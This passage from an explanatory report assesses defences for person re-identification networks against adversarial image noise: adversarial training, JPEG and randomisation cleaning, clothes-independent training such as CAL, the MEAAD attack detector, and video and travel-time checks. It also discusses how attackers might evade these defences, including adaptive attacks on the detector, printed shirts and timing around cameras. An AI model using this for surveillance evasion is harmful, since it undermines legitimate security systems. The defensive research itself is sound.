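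Training also takes much longer. One pass through Market-1501 took 20.7 seconds with standard training, 328.5 with adversarial training and 545.5 with the full method. Over 120 passes, that is about 41 minutes, 11 hours and 18 hours. Training the image generator presumably adds to this. Zhou and colleagues call their method's computational demands comparable to those of adversarial training, although it takes two thirds longer.

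Much of the protection disappears when the cameras change. A network trained with this defence on Market-1501 reached an mAP of 19.07% on clean Duke images and 6.17% on attacked ones, compared with 15.08% and 0.15% for an undefended network. The defence still helps, but neither network would be accurate enough to be of much use.

The defended network did much better against noise computed on other models. Noise from an undefended ResNet-50 lowered the defended network's mAP on Market-1501 only from 68.50% to 65.79%, and noise from a transformer lowered it to 62.65%. However, these were standard white-box attacks reused on a new target, without the extra training that helps attacks like MTGA and AP-Attack transfer.

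The three attacks that Zhou and colleagues tested all move the embedding as a whole, and none is cue-guided. A defence against them should also offer some protection against cue-guided noise, because if no allowed noise could move the embedding farther than a distance $r$, no part of it that encodes shoes or hair could move farther than $r$ either. But the defended network does not guarantee such a limit. Its mAP still falls by more than half under attack, so its embeddings evidently move a long way, and a different attack might move them in directions that the training did not cover.

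### Cleaning the image first

A developer can try to remove the noise before the image reaches the network, which avoids retraining it. Bian and colleagues tested AP-Attack against two such defences and against an adversarially trained ResNet. The first defence, JPEG compression, discards fine detail. The second, randomisation, typically resizes and pads the image by random amounts. The next table gives mAP. Its last column shows BOT without any defence. BOT was the target model in the JPEG test and probably also in the randomisation test.

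| Attack | Adversarially trained ResNet | Randomisation | JPEG | BOT, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 84.6% | 83.8% | 85.4% |
| MetaAttack, noise only | 67.1% | 67.8% | 57.9% | 26.3% |
| Mis-Ranking | 56.1% | 43.3% | 51.2% | 46.3% |
| MUAP | 53.6% | 48.5% | 57.4% | 42.9% |
| AP-Attack | 39.0% | 26.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |

Bian and colleagues report that AP-Attack lowers average mAP across the three defences from 80.0% to 31.1%, although the three clean scores in their table average 79.3%. Adversarial training works best, but the network still loses 44% of its mAP, compared with 67% under JPEG compression and 69% under randomisation. JPEG compression raises BOT's mAP under AP-Attack by only 5.8 points.

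The paper doesn't explain why cleaning does so little. One reason may be that a mild filter removes noise from some pixels and amplifies it in others. Suppose a filter rounds pixel values to multiples of 16, and the noise adds 8 to each value. A value of 90 becomes 98, and both round to 96, so the noise disappears. But a value of 100 becomes 108, and these round to 96 and 112, which doubles the change to 16. Over many values, the average change is still 8. JPEG divides the image into small blocks and rounds the strengths of the patterns in each, fine patterns more heavily than coarse ones. Noise that shifts a whole patch of a coat in one direction is a coarse pattern, so it can survive.

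Zhou and colleagues' comparison includes two simple filters, one that rounds pixel values and one that replaces each value with the median of its neighbours. Together they raised mAP under a white-box attack only from 0.20% to 1.33%. A stronger filter might remove more noise, but it would also blur logos, seams and other details that help tell people apart.

Cleaning works against some noise. Under MetaAttack, BOT scored 26.3% without a defence and 67.8% with randomisation. MetaAttack also transferred worst to other architectures, so its noise may depend on an exact match between pixels and weights, which even slight resizing disturbs. AP-Attack's noise has to work on many images and unfamiliar models, and noise that works across models may also withstand small changes to the image. This would explain the table, but it is a guess based on only four attacks.

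Kong and colleagues tried a learned filter against their own attack on attribute recognition, which should be easy to defend against because it adds the same pattern to every image. The filter helped considerably but did not fully restore the model's performance, so they also adjusted the text prompts that the model compares with the image. This brought performance closer to its original level.

### Relying less on clothes

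*Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (Gu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the clothes-based adversarial loss (CAL), one of the best-known methods for making a re-ID network less dependent on clothes. "Adversarial" here means that two parts of the network train against each other, and the method is unrelated to adversarial noise.

CAL treats every outfit of every person as a separate class. A woman photographed in two outfits belongs to two classes, and a stranger in an identical coat belongs to a third. In each round, an additional classifier first learns to recognise these outfits from the embedding. Training then fixes this classifier and changes the rest of the network so that the classifier confuses outfits of the same person. For one image with embedding $f$, the loss is

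$$L_{\text{CA}} = -\sum_{c \in S^{+}} q_c \log \frac{e^{f \cdot \varphi_c/\tau}}{e^{f \cdot \varphi_c/\tau} + \sum_{j \in S^{-}} e^{f \cdot \varphi_j/\tau}}$$

where $S^{+}$ contains the person's own outfits, $S^{-}$ contains everyone else's, $\varphi_c$ represents outfit $c$ in the classifier, and $\tau$ is a constant. The denominator leaves out the person's other outfits, so the network pays no penalty for an embedding that resembles them. The weights $q_c$ determine how strongly each outfit attracts the embedding. For somebody with two outfits, Gu and colleagues give 0.95 to the one in the image and 0.05 to the other, which keeps accuracy high when clothes stay the same.

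Gu and colleagues compared CAL with other ways of training the same ResNet-50 on PRCC:

| Training | Rank-1, same clothes | Rank-1, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 99.8% | 45.6% |
| Identity, and recognising outfits | 99.5% | 33.1% |
| Identity, and penalising all recognition of outfits | 89.6% | 19.3% |
| CAL | 100% | 55.2% |

Training the network to recognise outfits makes it worse at finding people who have changed clothes. Penalising all recognition of outfits is even worse, because each outfit belongs to only one person, so a network that can't tell outfits apart also gets worse at telling people apart. Clothes-based adversarial loss (CAL) avoids this by penalising the network only for distinguishing between outfits worn by the same person.

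DRDnet, by Huang and colleagues, uses language to separate clothes from identity, an approach called disentanglement. A vision-language model writes two descriptions of each training image, one of the whole person and one of the clothes alone. Training pulls the image's embedding towards the first description and reverses the training signal from the second. Since the first description also mentions clothes, the two signals partly oppose each other on clothes, which should leave hair, build and gender. Causal debiasing, which has a similar aim, estimates how much of a prediction comes from clothes and removes that part.

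Other methods give the network information about body shape or gait, such as silhouettes, poses or 3D body models. Gu and colleagues report that three of these methods scored between 33.3% and 54.5% on PRCC when people changed clothes. CAL did slightly better than the best of them using only ordinary images.

None of this makes a network ignore clothes. Gu and colleagues ran CAL on test images with the head and feet cut out. It still ranked the right person first for 95.9% of queries with the same clothes, but for only 24.5% with changed clothes. A network trained the ordinary way scored even lower on changed clothes, at 18.7%, so they conclude that CAL has learned something about body shape. But CAL evidently still uses clothes heavily when they match, and more than half of its accuracy on changed clothes depends on the head and feet.

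Feature maps, which show where a network responds most strongly, support this. The ordinary network responded strongly to faces and shoes. Gu and colleagues attribute the response to shoes to the training data, in which people mostly wore the same pair with different outfits. With CAL, the maps also highlighted hairstyle and body shape, so a haircut might cause more errors.

### Whether this also stops noise

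Methods like CAL should help when somebody changes coats, but they train only on unaltered images, so their training doesn't reward resistance to noise. They change which features the network uses, and noise can disturb the encoding of a face or hairstyle as well as a coat.

A simple calculation shows why relying on smaller cues may not be safer. Suppose a program multiplies each pixel value by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Noise that changes each value by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift the total by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the program uses 60,000 values from the clothes, each with a weight of 1, the largest shift is $60{,}000\,\varepsilon$. If it instead uses 20,000 values from the head and needs weights of 3 to separate people equally well, the largest shift is the same. A real network is far more complicated, but it may also have to amplify small differences if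 it can't use large ones, which would amplify the noise too.

Such methods might still help for two reasons. Noise designed using a surrogate model that relies on coats might not fool a target model that relies on faces and build. A system that uses only silhouettes also doesn't use the colours and textures that faint noise alters, so the noise would have to fool the separate program that draws the outline. This possible protection would lower accuracy, however. On CCVID, a collection of videos with clothing changes, a silhouette-based method called GaitSet reached 71.0% rank-1 accuracy on changed clothes, compared with 81.7% for CAL.

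As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a clothes-changing re-ID model under an adversarial noise attack. Gu and colleagues tested CAL only without such noise. The separate literature on gait recognition may contain relevant tests.

### Detecting an attacked query

A system can also look for signs of an attack in its search results, without changing the network. In *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced MEAAD, which they describe as the first detector of attacks on re-ID. It runs each query through several re-ID models and examines the top 15 results from each. The images returned for a normal query tend to resemble the query and one another, and different models tend to return the same ones. An attack makes the results less consistent.

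With four models, MEAAD turns these comparisons into 540 numbers: 60 similarities between the query and its results, 420 similarities among the results, and 60 measures of agreement between models. A small network then classifies the query as normal or attacked. When the attack was Mis-Ranking, it was right for 98.5% of queries on Market-1501 and 95.3% on the Duke images. Its accuracy on Market-1501 was 99.6% for advPattern's printed patterns, which Wang and colleagues added digitally. In a separate test with four attacks designed for classifiers, a detector trained on one attack was right at least 93.7% of the time on the others.

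These accuracies come from tests in which half the queries were attacked. In practice, attacks would be rare, so most alarms might be false. Suppose a detector misclassifies 1.5% of normal queries and 1.5% of attacked ones, and 10 of 10,000 queries are attacked. It would probably catch all 10 but also raise about 150 false alarms.

The benchmark may also make detection too easy, because everyone in the query set appears in the gallery. In a real search, the person may never have passed another camera. The top results would then be different strangers, and the detector could flag an unaltered query as an attack.

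An attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it. Wang and colleagues added a term rewarding consistent results to an attack. This lowered MEAAD's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points when the attacker knew only the target model, and by 3.5 points when the attacker knew all the models. They then tried to make every model return the same wrong person. This worked for only 211 of 3,368 queries, and MEAAD detected 88.6% of those, so about 24 went undetected.

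MEAAD did well against the attacks of 2021, but it predates cue-guided noise. AP-Attack is designed to work on many models at once, though those models may not all return the same wrong people. An attack that steers an image towards a chosen description, as R2TUA does in text search, seems harder for this kind of detector to catch, because the wrong results would resemble one another. A real change of coat could also produce consistent results, such as many people in red coats, which would not trigger the detector.

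### Several frames, times and places

Using several video frames makes re-ID more accurate even without an attack. On CCVID, Gu and colleagues' ordinary network ranked the right person first in 63.1% of queries where the person had changed clothes when it used only the first frame of each test video, and in 77.3% when it averaged the embeddings from the whole video.

Averaging also limits an attacker who can alter only some of the frames. If noise shifts one embedding in ten by a distance of 1, the average moves by only 0.1. But if the attacker alters all ten and each embedding shifts the same way, the average moves by the full distance. An attacker with access to the video stream could probably do this, since AP-Attack's generator is fast enough for live video. An attacker wearing a printed shirt doesn't need that access to alter every frame.

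Software can check a match against time and place, which don't depend on appearance. If two cameras are ten minutes' walk apart, it can reject a match between sightings two minutes apart. This also shortens the list an operator has to search. If an attack put 4,000 wrong images ahead of the right one and travel times ruled out 99% of them, about 40 would remain, few enough for an operator to look through.

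Checking travel times between cameras doesn't fix the embedding, and it depends on accurate clocks and a realistic range of walking speeds. Someone could avoid a match by waiting between cameras until their travel time falls outside the expected range, or impersonate a person who was nearby at the right time.
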